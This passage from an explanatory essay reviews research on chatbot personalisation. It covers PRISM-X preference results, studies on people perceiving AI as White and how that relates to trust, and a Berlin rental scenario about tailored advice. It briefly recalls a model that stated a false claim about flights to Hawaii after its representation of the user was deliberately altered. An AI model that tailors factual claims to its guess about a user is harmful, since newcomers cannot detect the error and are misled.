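*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested people's preferences more directly. In September 2025, the researchers had 530 participants from the earlier PRISM study, born in 52 countries, talk to four versions of Llama 3.1 side by side without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, and another received a written description of the participant in its system message, much as a chatbot with a stored profile would. The researchers had trained the other two on ratings that PRISM participants gave in 2023, and one of these also learned each person's individual preferences.

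The table shows how often participants chose each version's first reply as their favourite. If they had no preference, each version would be chosen 25 per cent of the time.

| Version | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and the individual's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% |

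Participants therefore liked the model less when it had the description than when it had no information. They also picked the reply that felt most personalised, and the version with the description came last again. In 79 per cent of cases, their favourite reply was also the one they picked as most personalised. People may call a reply personalised because they like it, whether or not the model knows anything about them.

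This doesn't show that participants disliked tailoring itself, because the version with the description also wrote shorter replies, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the ordinary model. Its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers also used fairly small open models, and they expect descriptions to work better with the strongest models.

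The content of the description may matter too. Participants whose version received only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, rated it 52 out of 100 on average. Those whose version also received a summary of their preferences rated it 59. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between these versions minimal, but this seven-point gap is larger than the gap between the ordinary model and either of the trained ones.

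Participants rated personalisation based on preferences they had stated or ratings they had given at 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer what they want from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. The share of participants who asked for personalised guidance when describing an ideal chatbot rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025. Together, these results may mean that people want answers that suit them but would rather explain what suits them than have a chatbot guess.

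The sample covered 52 countries, but about 42 per cent of participants were born in the United Kingdom or the United States. Only three participants were born in India and one in Nigeria, so the results provide little evidence of what Indian or Nigerian users want. It is also unclear how many users want a chatbot to adopt their dialect. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, GPT-4's attempts to match people's English made its replies more stereotyped, so imitation meant to seem familiar can easily offend.

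### Perceived race and trust

Trust also depends on what people assume about the chatbot. People in the United States, Japan and India tend to associate AI with White people, even when a system has no face, voice or name. This is the main finding of *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026), described in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026).

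In one study, 459 American adults, divided equally among White, Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, chose a racial group for six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car. On average, they chose White for 72 per cent of the technologies. A list of races may push people into choosing one, so in another study 465 Americans could write any answer they liked. They named a race for 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were White, or about 53 per cent of all answers. The pattern was similar whatever the participant's own race.

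According to Dolan, people who saw AI as White also tended to trust its recommendations more. This doesn't establish that perceived race causes the trust, since stereotypes about who is competent may lead people who consider AI competent to picture it as White. The researchers came closer to testing cause by varying how they described the training data of otherwise identical systems. When they said the data came from Black and Latino adults, participants gave the system less intellectually demanding work than when they said it came from White adults or didn't specify.

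If a company tries to serve a minority group better and advertises its chatbot as trained on that group's data, some people may trust the chatbot less with difficult questions, even if its answers are more accurate. The bias may also affect members of minority groups. In a cooperative game experiment reported in *Computational cognitive modeling*, non-White participants viewed AI teammates presented as White more positively than those presented as Black.

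Such judgements may matter less after months of everyday use. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, which is about humanoid robots, reports that researchers disagree about whether racial bias persists outside the laboratory. A text chatbot gives people even fewer visual reminders of race than a robot does. Many users also consult one daily and may come to judge it by how well it works.

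### When the user doesn't know the place

Tailoring is harder to detect when people use a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar country. Suppose a Vietnamese engineer moves to Berlin and asks how large a deposit landlords require. The chatbot gives a figure and recommends a guarantor. The recommendation may reflect normal practice in Berlin, or the chatbot may have assumed that a foreigner will struggle to prove their income. Someone who grew up in Berlin could probably tell which, but the engineer doesn't know what is normal there.

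The false claim about flights to Hawaii shows that a model's representation of the user can affect what it presents as fact. A frequent traveller from Los Angeles might recognise the error, but a newcomer would have little reason to question it. The answer came from a deliberate change to the model's activations, so it doesn't show how often ordinary tailoring produces false statements.

The engineer might find out by comparing answers with a German colleague who had asked the same question. If only the engineer's answer mentions a guarantor, both may wonder which answer is right for Berlin. The difference could come from their names, an earlier conversation or chance, and they may come to distrust both answers, including the correct one. This is a prediction, since none of these user studies had people from different cultures compare answers.

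TalkTuner wouldn't have solved the engineer's problem, because it doesn't display nationality or ethnicity. Participants suggested adding ethnicity, but even a label such as "Vietnamese, 80 per cent" wouldn't show whether the guess had affected the advice about a guarantor. The chatbot could help more by first stating the usual rule for tenants in Berlin, then adding separately that some landlords ask newcomers for a guarantor. The engineer could then check the rule with a tenants' association and decide whether the point about newcomers applied.
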